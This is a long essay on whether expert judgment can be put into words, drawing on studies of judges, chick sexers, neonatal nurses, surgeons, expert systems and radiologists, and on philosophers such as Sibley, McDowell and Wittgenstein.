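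But most of the studies were about predicting people's health or behaviour from information that someone had already turned into numbers. A formula cannot use a patient's worrying posture until someone has recognised it as worrying. Formal procedures also don't always do better than human judgment, as the Basel doctors and the Danish phlebotomists showed.

### Situation sense

Unlike diagnoses, most court rulings have no later outcome that shows whether they were right. (Bail is a partial exception, since a released defendant either returns to court or does not, though nobody learns what the jailed defendants would have done.)

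Llewellyn wanted to explain why lawyers agree so much. He thought that rules and precedents seldom force a single result in a difficult case, yet lawyers can predict the outcome "to a truly amazing degree." He attributed this to situation sense, which lawyers develop through training and practice. They come to see a case as one of a familiar type, and they share a sense of how to resolve cases of that type.

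In the Cultural Cognition Project's *Return of the chick sexers*, Kahan describes teaching law students with two cases in which the defendant is guilty only if the deaths were "reasonably foreseeable". An arsonist whose fire kills firefighters is guilty if he could foresee a death by fire, whatever path the flames took. But when a factory explodes and kills its workers, the manufacturer is guilty only if it could foresee the particular way the explosion started, even if an inspector had warned it of the danger. The words "reasonably foreseeable" don't specify how precisely to describe a death. Students are baffled at first, but by the end of their training they see the difference as lawyers do.

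Kahan and colleagues tested whether this training protects judges from political bias. They asked 253 judges, 217 lawyers, 284 law students and 800 members of the American public to each decide two imaginary cases in which the law was ambiguous.

In the first case, the defendants had left 400 large, reusable water containers in a desert wildlife reserve on the Mexican border. The question was whether this broke a law against depositing "junk" or "debris". Half the participants read that the defendants were aid workers who had left the water for people entering the country illegally. The other half read that they were construction workers who planned to drink it while building a border fence.

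In the second case, a police officer had leaked confidential information about a job applicant to a family-planning centre. The applicant was hiding their views on abortion. The officer knew the information was confidential, but not that leaking it was a crime, and the law applied only to people who "knowingly violate" it. In one version, the centre gave out free information on birth control and abortion services, and the applicant opposed abortion. In the other, the centre was religious and counselled women against abortion, and the applicant supported abortion rights.

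The researchers also asked participants about equality and the role of government, and used the answers to predict which side they would sympathise with. These sympathies strongly affected how the public read the law, although they were irrelevant to its meaning. Among people who favoured both social hierarchy and individual self-reliance, 77% found the aid workers guilty of littering but only 41% found the fence builders guilty. Among people with the opposite values, 52% found the aid workers guilty and 74% found the fence builders guilty.

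The table gives each group's average split over the two cases. The split is how much more likely participants were to find a violation when that verdict suited their values than when it went against them.

| Group | Participants | Average split, in percentage points | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 800 | 22 | ±6 |
| Law students | 284 | 12 | ±14 |
| Lawyers | 217 | 2 | ±14 |
| Judges | 253 | −5 | ±12 |

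The judges' negative figure is too close to zero to be evidence that they leaned against their own values. Their results were about twenty times more likely with no bias than with a 10-point bias, but only about three times more likely than with a 5-point bias, so a small bias remains possible. The students' results were too uncertain to show whether the students differed from the public or had any bias.

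On climate change and the legalisation of marijuana, the judges and lawyers disagreed according to their values, much as the public did, so they were not simply more open-minded than other people. This suggests that whatever protected them in the two cases came from their legal training and worked only on legal questions.

Situation sense may not explain the result, though. Most of the judges and lawyers thought the officer had broken the law, and lawyers learn early on that ignorance of the law is usually no excuse. They could have been applying a rule they were able to state. The researchers also deliberately chose cases in which the participants' values were irrelevant. The justices who disagreed about obscenity were arguing over what the First Amendment protects, where a judge's view of free speech is a legitimate part of the argument. The experiment does not show that judges would agree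 in such cases.

### Agreement without an answer key

Kahan contrasts lawyers with chick sexers, whose judgments can be checked by keeping the chicks and seeing which ones grow into hens. With lawyers, he writes in the Cultural Cognition Project essay, "we have reliability only, without validity". By reliability he means the degree to which lawyers agree. Goldman used the same word for a process that usually leads to the truth, which is much closer to validity. The experiment showed that judges with different politics tend to agree about certain statutes, but it could not show that they had read them correctly.

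Kahan says he worries that the students he trains, whatever their politics, will all come to see the same outcome as right when it violates basic liberal principles. He is not worried about judges splitting along party lines. Something like the agreement he fears occurred in *Plessy v. Ferguson* (1896), when the U.S. Supreme Court upheld racially segregated railway carriages by seven votes to one. In 1954 it ruled unanimously against segregation in state schools. Very few people now doubt which decision was right, but they know this from moral and legal argument, not from a later outcome like the grown bird that shows whether a chick was sexed correctly.

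Agreement within a profession can also come from loyalty to a shared position. The Cultural Cognition Project's *Scientists & identity-protective cognition?* describes a 1993 experiment by Jonathan Koehler on scientists who had worked to defend or discredit research on extrasensory perception (ESP). He gave them a made-up study, with one version finding evidence for ESP and the other finding evidence against it. The scientists rated the study's methods more highly when they liked the result, and this bias was stronger among the sceptics. If Koehler had asked only sceptics about only one version, their agreement could have looked like expert judgment.

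Disagreement is more informative, because when two judges disagree on a yes-or-no question that has a right answer, one of them must be wrong. Two judges who disagree in 30% of cases therefore cannot average better than 85% correct. If changing an irrelevant detail changes people's verdicts, some of those verdicts must also be wrong. The public's 22-point split means that at least 11% of the verdicts from people with those values were mistaken, whichever reading of each law was correct.

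The legal scholars Chris Guthrie and Jeffrey Rachlinski and the federal magistrate judge Andrew Wistrich have used this method to find errors in judges' intuitions. In a study published in 2001, they asked 167 federal magistrate judges how much to award a man seriously injured by a truck. Some of the judges first had to rule on a request to dismiss the case because the damages did not exceed $75,000, the minimum for a federal court. The request was plainly hopeless given his injuries, but the judges who ruled on it awarded $882,000 on average, while the others awarded $1,249,000. Nobody can say what the right amount was, but a hopeless request should not have lowered the average award by $367,000.

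About 250 state judges took a standard test of three puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. Kahan and colleagues report that the judges averaged 1.23 correct answers and the general public about 0.65. The judges were therefore less likely than the general public to trust a wrong first impression, but they still got more than half the answers wrong.

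In experiments published in 2015, Wistrich, Rachlinski and Guthrie varied how sympathetic the parties were. Judges were more willing to accept a medical defence for using marijuana from a married accountant with three children than from an unemployed 19-year-old on probation for beating his ex-girlfriend. Liberal and conservative judges responded similarly. The researchers concluded that feelings about the parties had affected the judges' rulings.

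Kahan and colleagues point out that the two men's medical conditions also differed. The accountant had severe pain from bone cancer that would probably kill him within a year, while the younger man had occasional mild seizures. Since the law required a serious or debilitating condition, the judges may have been right to treat them differently. An experiment in which both men had the same illness could show whether sympathy affected the rulings.

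## The case that reasons can be shown but not listed

A doctor's good record may persuade a hospital to trust her, but it won't help a colleague who has looked at the same patient and seen nothing wrong. She may have no list of criteria to give him, but she might still point something out, or compare this patient with another, until he sees what she sees. Some philosophers think this counts as giving a reason, even if neither doctor could write down a rule that covers the next case.

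### Telling whether a feeling is genuine

The Austrian philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein gave an everyday example in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). Some people are better than others at telling whether an expression of feeling is genuine. He thought people could learn this from a teacher, through experience and the occasional tip rather than a course. There are rules, but they don't form a system, and only experienced people can apply them correctly.

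One tip for judging whether a crying man's grief is real might be to notice whether he checks who is watching. But a man in real grief may also look round because he is embarrassed, so the pupil still has to see which sort of look it is.

Someone who has only heard the man's behaviour described might stop doubting after seeing it. But as the philosopher Ben Sorgiovanni explains, Wittgenstein did not think all uncertainty about other people's feelings comes from missing evidence. We can be certain in some situations, while in others the rules of evidence would not settle the question even if we had all possible evidence.

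### Why no list makes a vase delicate

In *Aesthetic Concepts* (1959), the British philosopher Frank Sibley made a more detailed case about words such as "delicate", "graceful" and "garish", which take some perceptiveness to apply. He contrasts them with words for plain features, such as pale or curved, which anyone with normal eyes and intelligence can notice. A vase is delicate because of its plain features, but Sibley argues that no general description of those features guarantees that a vase is delicate.

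He argues that "delicate" differs from other complicated concepts. "Intelligent" has no neat definition either, but being good at chess can only count towards intelligence, and someone with enough such abilities is undeniably intelligent. An offer and an acceptance make a contract unless something like fraud or duress defeats it, so a person who knows that nothing does can conclude that there is a contract. But someone who hears that a vase is pale, slim and gently curved can still wonder whether it is delicate, because insipid vases can have those features too. Unlike skill at chess, a feature such as regular metre can count either way, giving one poem its power and making another monotonous.

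Sibley allows that plain features can rule out a judgment. For example, a painting made up only of pale blue and grey bars on a fawn background cannot be garish. He also allows that plain features can establish a judgment in a few exceptional cases, such as when a face is so disfigured that describing it settles that it is ugly.

### McDowell on kindness

The South African philosopher John McDowell applied a similar idea to ethics in *Virtue and Reason* (1979). He describes kindness as a reliable sensitivity to what a situation requires, and compares this sensitivity to perception. A kind person on the way to a party learns that a friend is in trouble and would welcome comfort. The friend's trouble stands out as the fact that matters, so they miss the party.

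You could turn this into a rule about comforting friends, but the rule would need exceptions. For example, sparing someone's feelings can be wrong if it violates another person's rights. McDowell thinks that however carefully people write a code of such rules, applying it mechanically will sometimes strike them as wrong, even though they have not changed their minds about how to live. He offers little evidence for this beyond its plausibility, and a supporter of codes could reply that people should add exceptions as they find them.

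McDowell's main argument, like Margolis's, is that following even the simplest rule takes more than the rule. In Wittgenstein's example, a pupil learns to add 2 and correctly writes 2, 4, 6 and so on up to 1000. He then writes 1004 and 1008, and thinks he is carrying on in the same way. His earlier answers could not have ruled this out. McDowell concludes that even in arithmetic we rely on a shared sense of what counts as doing the same thing, so a judgment about kindness is not irrational just because it relies on such a sense. That seems right, but people often disagree about what is kind, whereas nearly everyone continues the series in the same way.

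When people disagree, one of them may end up saying, "But don't you see?" McDowell thinks there is usually more to say. A skilful description of the case may help, or a reminder of why we have the concept. Such arguments cannot compel agreement as a proof does, but he insists that they appeal to reason.

### Two quiet children

Sibley lists what critics do to help people see a quality in a work. They point out plain features, name the quality, use metaphors, repeat themselves, wave their arms and compare one thing with another. Doctors can use comparison in much the same way.

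Suppose a senior doctor and a trainee are looking after a boy and a girl, both four years old, with asthma. An hour ago both children were wheezing loudly, and now both are lying still and quiet. The trainee thinks they are getting better. The senior doctor says the girl worries her, and the trainee objects that the girl is as calm as the boy.

The senior doctor asks the trainee to stand where he can see both beds while a nurse offers each child a toy. The boy asks whose it is and takes it. The girl's eyes follow the toy, but she doesn't reach for it. The doctor then tells him to watch them breathe. The boy's chest rises easily, while the skin between the girl's ribs pulls in at each breath. The trainee now sees that the girl is exhausted. She has stopped wheezing because she is moving too little air to make the sound.

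Both children were "still, quiet and no longer wheezing", but this was a good sign in the boy and a bad one in the girl. Reasons for acting can vary in the same way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016), a remark's being funny may be a reason to make it on one occasion and a reason not to on another.

The senior doctor could write down what she pointed out, and the trainee should look for it in the next child with asthma. But a shy child may also ignore a toy, and the trainee will have to tell shyness from exhaustion. The doctor could add a note about that too, but she cannot list in advance every comparison that might help.

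### When showing fails

Margolis's followers would say that the senior doctor prompted the trainee to see a pattern, but a good salesman can do that too. Sibley says that a critic who fails to convince a listener may eventually give up and conclude that one of them lacks sensitivity. If critics always blamed the listener, nothing could show that they were wrong.

But a reason given by comparison can fail in ways that people can check. If the skin between the girl's ribs is not pulling in, the senior doctor has given a bad reason, however convinced the trainee is. The senior doctor also has to be consistent. If the trainee finds a third child who matches the girl in everything the doctor pointed out, but whom the doctor considers well, the doctor must point out another difference or change one of her verdicts.

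The trainee should also be able to judge new cases without her. She could show him films of 20 other children, half of whom got worse. If he were guessing, he would get 15 or more right only about 2% of the time, so a score that high would suggest he had learned to see something.

Sibley's essay suggests another test. Someone who knows only some rules about delicacy will believe a false explanation of why a vase is delicate, while someone who can see delicacy will look at the vase and disagree. To test the trainee, the senior doctor could describe a healthy child as exhausted, as confidently as she would describe an exhausted one. If the trainee says he sees it too, he has been trusting her rather than looking.

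A critic can use most of these tests, but, as with obscenity, no later event shows who was right. Even if critics agree about every new vase, they may only have taught one another to see delicacy in whatever is fashionable.

### The argument that there must be a pattern

The strongest objection to this view comes from Jackson, Pettit and Smith (2000). *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* begins with the way plain facts change our moral judgments. We learn that someone broke a promise and think the act was wrong. Then we learn that breaking it saved a life, and we change our minds. If we find out that many more people died as a result, we think it was wrong after all.

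Most philosophers accept that two acts cannot differ morally unless they also differ in some other way. Similarly, an exact copy of a delicate vase must also be delicate. So in principle someone could describe every possible delicate object in full and join the descriptions with "or". But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that both sides of the debate refuse to call such a list a principle, because it would be full of irrelevant detail and explain nothing.

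Jackson, Pettit and Smith therefore need a further argument, which Tsu (2012) sets out and criticises in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*. Wittgenstein pointed out that games resemble one another in overlapping ways but have no single feature in common. Yet people who have seen enough games can tell whether something new is a game. Jackson, Pettit and Smith argue that this would be inexplicable unless games followed some pattern, however complicated, that people had picked up.

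The example of the doctor's twenty weak cues supports this view. If each cue is either present or absent, there are 1,048,576 possible combinations. A doctor who has seen a thousand patients has met fewer than one in a thousand of these. If serious illness were scattered among the combinations at random, she could learn nothing from her experience about a new one.

Her best rule, which takes one line to state, was to call a patient seriously ill if at least twelve cues were present. It covers 263,950 combinations of cues, which would fill a large book if listed. Three patients who satisfy the rule may have no cue that all three share. So a short rule might cover games even if they have no common feature.

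The objection also draws on how people argue. Someone who opposes contraception because it is unnatural can expect to be asked whether they also oppose spectacles, which are unnatural too. The test of the senior doctor's consistency relies on the same idea, that different verdicts require a difference between the cases. Anyone who gives reasons by comparison has to accept this idea, but finding a difference between two children is much easier than finding a rule for all children.

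### Replies to the argument

One reply is that people could learn a pattern only if its description were fairly short, and nobody has produced a convincing short description for games. But people learn many patterns they cannot state, including much of the grammar of their own language. The reply works better as a point about justification. A description with a quarter of a million entries may exist, but it would be useless in practice because the senior doctor could not recite it and the trainee could not check the girl against it.

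Another reply draws on the psychologist Eleanor Rosch's work on typical examples. People recognise robins as birds faster than they recognise penguins as birds, which suggests that they learn what typical birds are like rather than what all birds have in common. But likeness to a typical bird is also a pattern, which you could describe by giving each feature a weight, adding up the weights and setting a minimum score.

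Tsu offers jade as a counterexample, because people use the word for two different minerals, jadeite and nephrite. The example is not very persuasive, because "jadeite or nephrite" is a short description, and someone who had seen only jadeite would probably not call nephrite "jade" unless the two looked alike.

McDowell's approach suggests a better reply, which is that the cases may belong together because of people's interests rather than anything in the cases themselves. McNaughton and Rawling, in *Naturalism and Normativity*, give the example of tin openers. They are physical objects, but physics has no concept of purpose, so it gives no reason to group them together. A person who knows why people open tins can recognise a new design without working out a physical formula for tin openers.

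Tsu describes an elderly man who puts on colourful clothes and dances for his aged parents. A Chinese observer may see this as filial piety. An outsider could watch several such performances and notice everything they had in common, but still not understand why they were acts of filial piety. To judge new cases, the outsider would have to learn what matters to the people involved.

Jackson, Pettit and Smith could answer that a full description can include the people making the judgments. A joke is funny, for example, if it would make a certain audience laugh. This may be true, but it describes the audience and would not help someone who had missed the joke. Jackson, Pettit and Smith seem to be right that nobody could judge new cases reliably without some regularity in the cases or in the people judging them. But it doesn't follow that anyone could use a description of that regularity as a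 reason.

### A network trained on photographs of vases

A neural network could test part of this disagreement. Suppose a critic labels 10,000 photographs of vases as delicate or not, and a network trained on them matches her verdicts on 95% of new photographs. The network receives only the colour and brightness of each point in a photograph. Its weights, the numbers set by training, therefore amount to a finite description, in those terms, of roughly which photographs she calls delicate.

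Such a result would support Jackson, Pettit and Smith, at least for vases like those in the photographs. It would also count against one of Sibley's claims. Sibley imagined a man without taste who works out rules for delicacy and often says the right thing. He thought this man "might as easily have been wrong as right" if the object had been slightly different, but a network that was right 95% of the time would do better than that.

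But a 95% success rate is consistent with Sibley's main claim, that plain features do not guarantee delicacy. He also said that the man "has not seen, but guessed", and a high score would not show whether the network had done more than guess. If most of the delicate vases stood on white cloth, it might have learned to recognise the cloth. The network also would not help the critic convince a doubter, who could not check millions of numbers by looking at a vase. Whether people can turn a network's calculations into usable rules is a separate question. And because the critic supplied all the labels, the network's success would show only that her verdicts were predictable.

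### Likeness in the law

Courts often decide cases by comparison. In *Adams v. New Jersey Steamboat Co.* (1896), a thief stole money from a passenger's cabin at night. Innkeepers had to repay guests for such thefts even if they had not been careless, but railways did not have to repay sleeping-car passengers. New York's highest court compared the cabin with a room at an inn and a berth in a sleeping car, called the steamboat a "floating inn" and made the company pay. It reasoned that a passenger can expect more safety in a locked cabin than in an open berth on a train.

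Sceptics think the comparison adds nothing to the court's reasoning. A green hat is like a green truck in one respect and unlike it in many others, so a court needs a principle for deciding which similarities matter. Once it has that principle, it can decide the case directly. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin called an analogy "a way of stating a conclusion, not a way of reaching one."

Defenders of analogy reply that a lawyer can be guided by a principle without having it in mind. In *Donoghue v Stevenson* (1932), the House of Lords held that a woman could sue the maker of a bottle of ginger beer that she said contained a decomposed snail. Few people would connect this with a car that has a defective wheel, but a lawyer who knows the law of negligence may see at once that neither buyer could have discovered the defect. Psychological research suggests that people who draw analogies usually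 go straight from one case to another, without consciously recalling a principle. Legal training seems to help lawyers see legal similarities, though there is no evidence that it makes them better at analogies in general.

However, lawyers can often state the likeness between two cases once they have seen it. In 1914 the California Supreme Court held that the owner of a lift owed its passengers the same high degree of care as a railway, but didn't explain what made the two alike. The next year, a note in the *Yale Law Journal* explained in one sentence that passengers in both cases entrust their lives to whoever operates the car.

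Sibley himself thought that precedents work differently from examples of delicacy. To use a precedent, you have to understand which of its features mattered, and that commits you to applying the same reason to later cases, as Schauer described. If a steamboat is like an inn because its cabins lock, the reason also applies to the next boat with locked cabins. A critic who calls one vase delicate because of its pale glaze isn't committed to calling the next pale vase delicate.

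### Scoring a skater

Chad Oldfather, an American law professor, thinks judging in court is closer to taste than this suggests. At his confirmation hearing in 2005, Chief Justice John Roberts compared judges to umpires, who apply rules but don't make them. Oldfather (2018), in *Aesthetic Judging*, prefers to compare them to figure skating and gymnastics judges. A baseball team can play badly and still win by scoring more runs, but a skater wins on the quality of the performance, so there is no winner until the judges have scored it.

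The rules of sports scored by judges use words like "flow", "form" and "artistry". Oldfather thinks that words cannot specify these standards in enough detail. A judge learns them by watching hundreds or thousands of performances and seeing which ones more experienced judges admire. He argues that courts also rely on standards that nobody can fully put into words.

As Oldfather recognises, this invites the suspicion that bias or politics decides the result. He thinks both systems need the protection of long training in shared norms and of procedures such as conflict-of-interest rules. Such rules can stop a judge from scoring her own pupil, but training can also pass on a shared prejudice, much as Kahan feared with his law students. A court probably owes people more explanation than a skating panel does, because skaters choose to compete and most defendants do not choose to be in court.

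Skating judges now explain their scores in more detail than they used to. At the 2002 Winter Olympics, a French judge said she had been pressured to vote for a Russian pair. Judges then gave each performance two overall marks out of six. The sport has since adopted a system that assigns a value to every jump and spin, and judges grade how well the skater performed each one. They still give separate marks for broader qualities such as presentation, which depend on a trained eye. But a skater who thinks the panel was unfair can now compare the score for a particular jump with the score another skater received for the same jump.

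## How much of an expert's judgment can be put into words

Someone else may be able to describe what an expert can only point to. The psychologist Irving Biederman tried on and off for almost twenty years to work out from a page of photographs how newly hatched male chicks differ from females. Then he met a chick sexer and asked him to circle the part that mattered.

### A minute's instruction in chick sexing

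Heimer Carlson, a chick sexer who had sorted about 55 million chicks in 50 years, circled the "bead", a bump about the size of a pinhead. Once Biederman and Shiffrar (*Sexing Day-Old Chicks*, 1987) knew where to look, they found a simple contrast. The bump bulges outwards in males and is flat or concave in females. They sketched this, and Carlson agreed with the sketch.

They then asked 36 students and academics with no experience of chicks to sort the 18 photographs. Half of these novices then spent about a minute reading a page of instructions. The instructions explained where to find the bump and described a male's as round, like a ball or a watermelon, and a female's as flat, or pointed like an upside-down pine tree. When these novices sorted the photographs again, their accuracy rose from 60.5% to 84%. The others sorted them again without instructions, and their accuracy fell from 59.0%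 to 54.1%, so repeating the task was not enough to produce the improvement.

Five professional chick sexers averaged 72% correct on the same photographs. The photographs came from an article about rare and difficult types, so Biederman and Shiffrar also calculated how each group would have scored if each type had appeared as often as it does in ordinary flocks.

| Group | Correct on the 18 photographs | Adjusted for how common each type is |
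|---|---|---|
| Novices before instruction | 60.5% | 65.3% |
| Novices after instruction | 84% | 89.8% |
| Professionals | 72% | 84.1% |

The instructed novices also began to make the professionals' mistakes. The correlation between the two groups' scores on each picture rose from 0.21 before instruction to 0.82 afterwards. This suggests that the professionals were also responding to the shape of the bump. In one photograph of a female, the camera angle made a concave bump look convex, and all five professionals called the chick male.

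The experiment does not show that a page of text can replace a professional. The researchers worked out their rule from the same 18 photographs they used in the test, and new photographs would have been a fairer trial. The professionals were also at a disadvantage, because with a live chick they can squeeze the bump and watch its shape change. They estimated their best accuracy at work to be about 99.4%. The novices had not learned how to hold a chick and open its vent.

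Chick sexers can say some of what they see, contrary to the story that made them a favourite example for philosophers such as Brandom. The sexers whom Biederman and Shiffrar interviewed said they looked at the bead, and some described males as "round" and females as "pointy". None remembered seeing a simple diagram during training. They had learned by sexing live birds while an expert checked the results.

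They also said that they matched each chick to a "type". One sexer counted 45 types for each sex, and another had heard that there were more than a thousand. Sexers took two or three months to reach 95% accuracy, but some needed years to learn the rarest types. They could need that extra accuracy to make any money. In the 1960s, one hatchery paid sexers a cent for each chick they sexed correctly and charged them 35 cents for each mistake, so they had to be right more than 97% of the time to earn anything.

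A short rule therefore seems to cover the common cases, while the rare ones take up most of the training. Biederman and Shiffrar thought an album of rare types, with the important features marked, would speed up that part of the training too, but they did not test one.

### Asking nurses about real incidents

When the signs of an illness appear over several hours, a nurse cannot circle them on a photograph, but researchers can ask her about a particular baby. In the critical decision method, an interviewer asks an expert to recall a real incident and goes through it with her several times. The expert first tells the story. In later passes, the interviewer establishes the order of events and asks what she noticed at each point, what she expected to happen and what would have changed her mind.

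Kahneman and Klein describe how Crandall and Getchell-Reiter used this method in 1993 with nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit. The nurses could recognise that a baby was developing a life-threatening infection before the blood tests came back positive, but at first they could not explain how. When the interviewers asked about specific babies, the nurses described a range of cues, some of which had not appeared in the medical or nursing literature. A few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults.

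A list of cues may still leave out how to use them. *A Cognitive Task Analysis of NICU Nurses Patient Assessment Skills* (Miletello, 1995) gives the example of necrotising enterocolitis, a dangerous bowel disease that mostly affects premature babies. Each of its early signs is likely to appear at some point during a baby's stay, whether or not the baby has the disease. Experienced nurses keep track of the signs and notice when several appear together.

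Suppose there are five such signs, and a baby without NEC shows each one on 10% of days. If the signs occur independently, the baby will show at least one on 41% of days, but three or more on fewer than 1%. A new nurse who had memorised all five signs and reacted to each one would raise far too many false alarms. An experienced nurse could tell her to wait for a cluster, so this part of the skill can also be put into words, but the interviewer has to know to ask about it.

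Interviews like these cannot show how accurate the cues are. Nurses probably remember the babies they were right about better than those they worried about needlessly, and they know how each case ended. To find out whether a cue predicts infection, someone would have to record it for every baby on the ward, including those who stay well. Researchers still use the method to design teaching. *Using the Delphi Technique and Critical Decisions Method* (2026) draws on interviews about recognising sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, to create training scenarios for nursing students.

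### The steps surgeons leave out

Experts may also leave things out when they believe they are explaining everything. For *Assessing the teaching of procedural skills* (2008), Sullivan, Ortega and colleagues filmed three surgeons teaching junior doctors to perform a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a flexible camera. All three surgeons were known as outstanding teachers, and the researchers asked them to think aloud and be as thorough as possible.

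Afterwards, an interviewer went through the films with the surgeons and asked what they had done and decided at each stage. This is a form of cognitive task analysis, which breaks a skill into actions and the decisions behind them. The interviews produced a list of 26 essential steps and 16 decisions, and the researchers checked how many of these each surgeon had mentioned while teaching.

| Surgeon | Steps for which they said what to do | Steps for which they said how to do it | Decisions mentioned |
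|---|---|---|---|
| A | 61% | 50% | 43% |
| B | 46% | 30% | 25% |
| C | 50% | 26% | 38% |

One of the decisions was how hard the surgeon could push without hurting the patient. A trainee who is told only to "pass through the splenic flexure", a sharp bend in the bowel, knows where the camera goes next but not when to stop pushing.

Sullivan and colleagues explain the gaps by saying that surgeons lose conscious access to steps they have practised for years. Another possible explanation is that the surgeons left out steps they could have described if asked. Sullivan and colleagues built the list from interviews with the same three surgeons, so at least one of them must have been able to state each item when asked the right question. The list cannot include anything that none of them could describe, so the percentages show how much surgeons leave unsaid when they teach, but not how much is impossible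 to say.

*The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014) reports a later study that also measured how much an interviewer's questions help experts describe a task. Three surgeons taught a cricothyrotomy, an emergency operation that opens the airway through the front of the neck. The researchers compared what the surgeons said with a list of 46 items, drawn up partly from interviews with three other surgeons. While teaching, the surgeons left out 51% of the actions and 73% of the decisions on average. In later interviews, they described 44% of the items unprompted and 66% after the interviewer's questions.

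Questioning therefore recovered a good deal, but each surgeon still missed about a third of a list that other surgeons had helped to write. Interviewing several experts seems to work better than interviewing one for longer. Sullivan and colleagues cite an estimate that capturing one hour of expert work takes 30 to 35 hours. The effort may be worth it, since the two randomised studies they knew of in surgery both found that trainees learned more from a course built this way.

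### Writing rules for expert systems

Programmers had more reason than teachers to put everything into words, because a computer could not fill in a missing step. In the 1970s and 1980s they built expert systems, programs that applied if-then rules obtained largely by questioning specialists. One of the best known was MYCIN, which researchers at Stanford wrote to recommend antibiotics for serious infections.

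MYCIN had several hundred rules. In a typical one, if a bacterium had a certain shape, reacted to a stain in a certain way and grew without oxygen, that was some evidence that it belonged to a particular group. The doctors had to supply both the rules and a number for the strength of the evidence in each. In a test published in 1979, eight specialists judged recommendations for ten patients with meningitis without knowing who had made them. They found 65% of MYCIN's recommendations acceptable, while the figures for five members of Stanford's medical faculty ranged from 42.5% to 62.5%.

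So written rules could match specialists on a narrow problem, but extending this success to other problems proved difficult. Edward Feigenbaum, a founder of the field, said the main bottleneck was getting knowledge out of experts and into programs. The rules also needed constant upkeep. Digital Equipment Corporation used a system called XCON to work out which parts a customer's computer needed, and its staff had to keep revising thousands of rules as the products changed.

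*Cognitive expertise research and knowledge engineering* (Bolger, 1995) reviewed what psychologists had learned about experts that might help people who build expert systems. People find it particularly hard to weigh and combine many cues, whether or not they are experts, so an expert is a poor source for the numbers in a program like MYCIN. Experts may also use information that does not help. In one study, professional soil judges considered materials irrelevant to the distinctions they were trying to make, though these materials may have mattered for other kinds of soil.

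Some of the rules experts state are wrong. In a baseball example that Bolger retells, Bucky Dent, normally an average player, did exceptionally well for the New York Yankees in a World Series. The team later made him manager on the theory that he performed well when it mattered, and did terribly for a time under him. A programmer who faithfully recorded that theory in a system would have built in the mistake.

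The history of expert systems is therefore weaker evidence for Polanyi's view than it may seem. The programmers may have had difficulties because much expert knowledge cannot be stated, or because collecting rules is expensive, the rules go out of date, and some of what experts say is false.

### Fitting a formula to an expert's decisions

Researchers do not have to ask an expert how much weight she gives each cue. They can estimate the weights from her decisions. In 1960 the psychologist Paul Hoffman proposed doing this with linear regression, which finds the weights that best reproduce a set of judgments:

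predicted judgment = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₙxₙ

Each x is the patient's score on one cue, and each b is that cue's weight in the formula. The researcher fits the formula to the judge's own judgments, so he or she doesn't need to know which of them were correct. Most of the formulas that Meehl compared with experts had instead been fitted to what actually happened.

Hoffman also suggested a way to describe how much a judge relies on each cue. Put all the cues and judgments on the same scale, multiply each cue's weight by its correlation with the judgments, and divide by the total for all the cues. Suppose one cue has a weight of 0.6 and a correlation of 0.7, and another has a weight of 0.3 and a correlation of 0.5. The products are 0.42 and 0.15, so the first cue gets 74% of the credit and the second 26%. (Whether the judge would report the same percentages is another question.)

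In 1970 Lewis Goldberg studied 29 clinical psychologists who had each judged whether 861 patients were psychotic or neurotic, using only the patients' scores on the 11 scales of a personality questionnaire. He fitted a separate formula to each psychologist's judgments. On average, the psychologists' judgments correlated 0.28 with the patients' actual diagnoses, while the formulas' predictions correlated 0.31.

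A formula fitted to an expert's judgments can be more accurate than the expert because, as Bolger explains, it applies the same weights every time. Suppose a psychologist's judgments correlate at 0.8 with the formula fitted to them, and the formula correlates at 0.5 with the truth. If the part of her judgment that the formula misses is only noise, her judgments correlate with the truth at 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.4.

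That part may also contain knowledge, such as a sign that matters only in combination with another. If its correlation with the truth is c, her overall correlation is 0.4 + 0.6c, and she does better than the formula when c is more than about 0.17. So a psychologist who says that her judgment goes beyond any formula could be right, but she will beat the formula only if the extra part is accurate enough to make up for her inconsistency. For most of Goldberg's psychologists, it evidently was not accurate enough. They might have done better if they had met the patients, because they could have noticed things the questionnaire did not cover. Bolger cites studies of loan officers that offer some support for the idea that people are good at spotting rare but decisive facts.

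A formula that predicts a judge well may not describe how she thinks. Hoffman called such formulas "paramorphic", borrowing a term for minerals that have the same chemical composition but a different crystal structure. In 1974 Robyn Dawes and Bernard Corrigan replaced the weights in Goldberg's formulas with random ones, keeping only whether each cue counted for or against psychosis. The average correlation with the diagnoses was 0.30, almost the same as before. When they gave every cue equal weight, it was 0.34. If such different weights work about equally well, a formula's success is little evidence that its weights match the psychologist's own.

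A formula fitted to an expert's judgments also reproduces her mistakes. A formula fitted directly to the diagnoses reached 0.46, so the questionnaire contained much more information than the psychologists used. They would have gained more from better weights than from applying their own more consistently.

### Half a second with a mammogram

Radiologists' first impressions of mammograms (breast X-rays) may be harder to put into words than the judgments of the sexers, nurses or surgeons. Evans, Haygood and colleagues (2016), in *A half-second glimpse often lets radiologists identify breast cancer cases*, showed experienced radiologists each mammogram for half a second. The radiologists rated how abnormal it seemed, then marked on an outline of the breast where they thought the abnormality was.

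When they saw one breast at a time, they separated abnormal images from normal ones well enough that, given one of each, they would have picked the abnormal one about 79% of the time. But when they tried to mark where the abnormality was, their marks were not significantly more accurate than random ones, which would have landed on it about 6% of the time.

The radiologists also did better than chance with images of a woman's healthy breast when the cancer was in the other one. Given one of these images and one from a woman without cancer, they would have correctly picked the woman with cancer about 66% of the time. These images contained no tumour for them to point to. They also didn't seem to be relying on the density of the breast tissue, since their ratings of abnormality had almost no correlation with other radiologists' ratings of density.

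Evans and colleagues then showed radiologists small squares of tissue, each about an eighth of a breast. Even squares without a tumour carried a faint signal, which let the radiologists pick correctly about 60% of the time. If eight such squares were independent, together they would raise that to about 75% to 79%. The radiologists managed only 66% with a whole healthy breast, so the squares probably repeat some of the same information. Radiologists may also be unable to take in all eight in half a second.

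These impressions would be no use as a diagnosis. About 0.3% of women who attend screening have breast cancer. A radiologist who picked correctly 79% of the time might call 72% of the cancers abnormal, along with 28% of the healthy images. If she called an image abnormal, the probability of cancer would rise from 0.3% to only about 0.8%.

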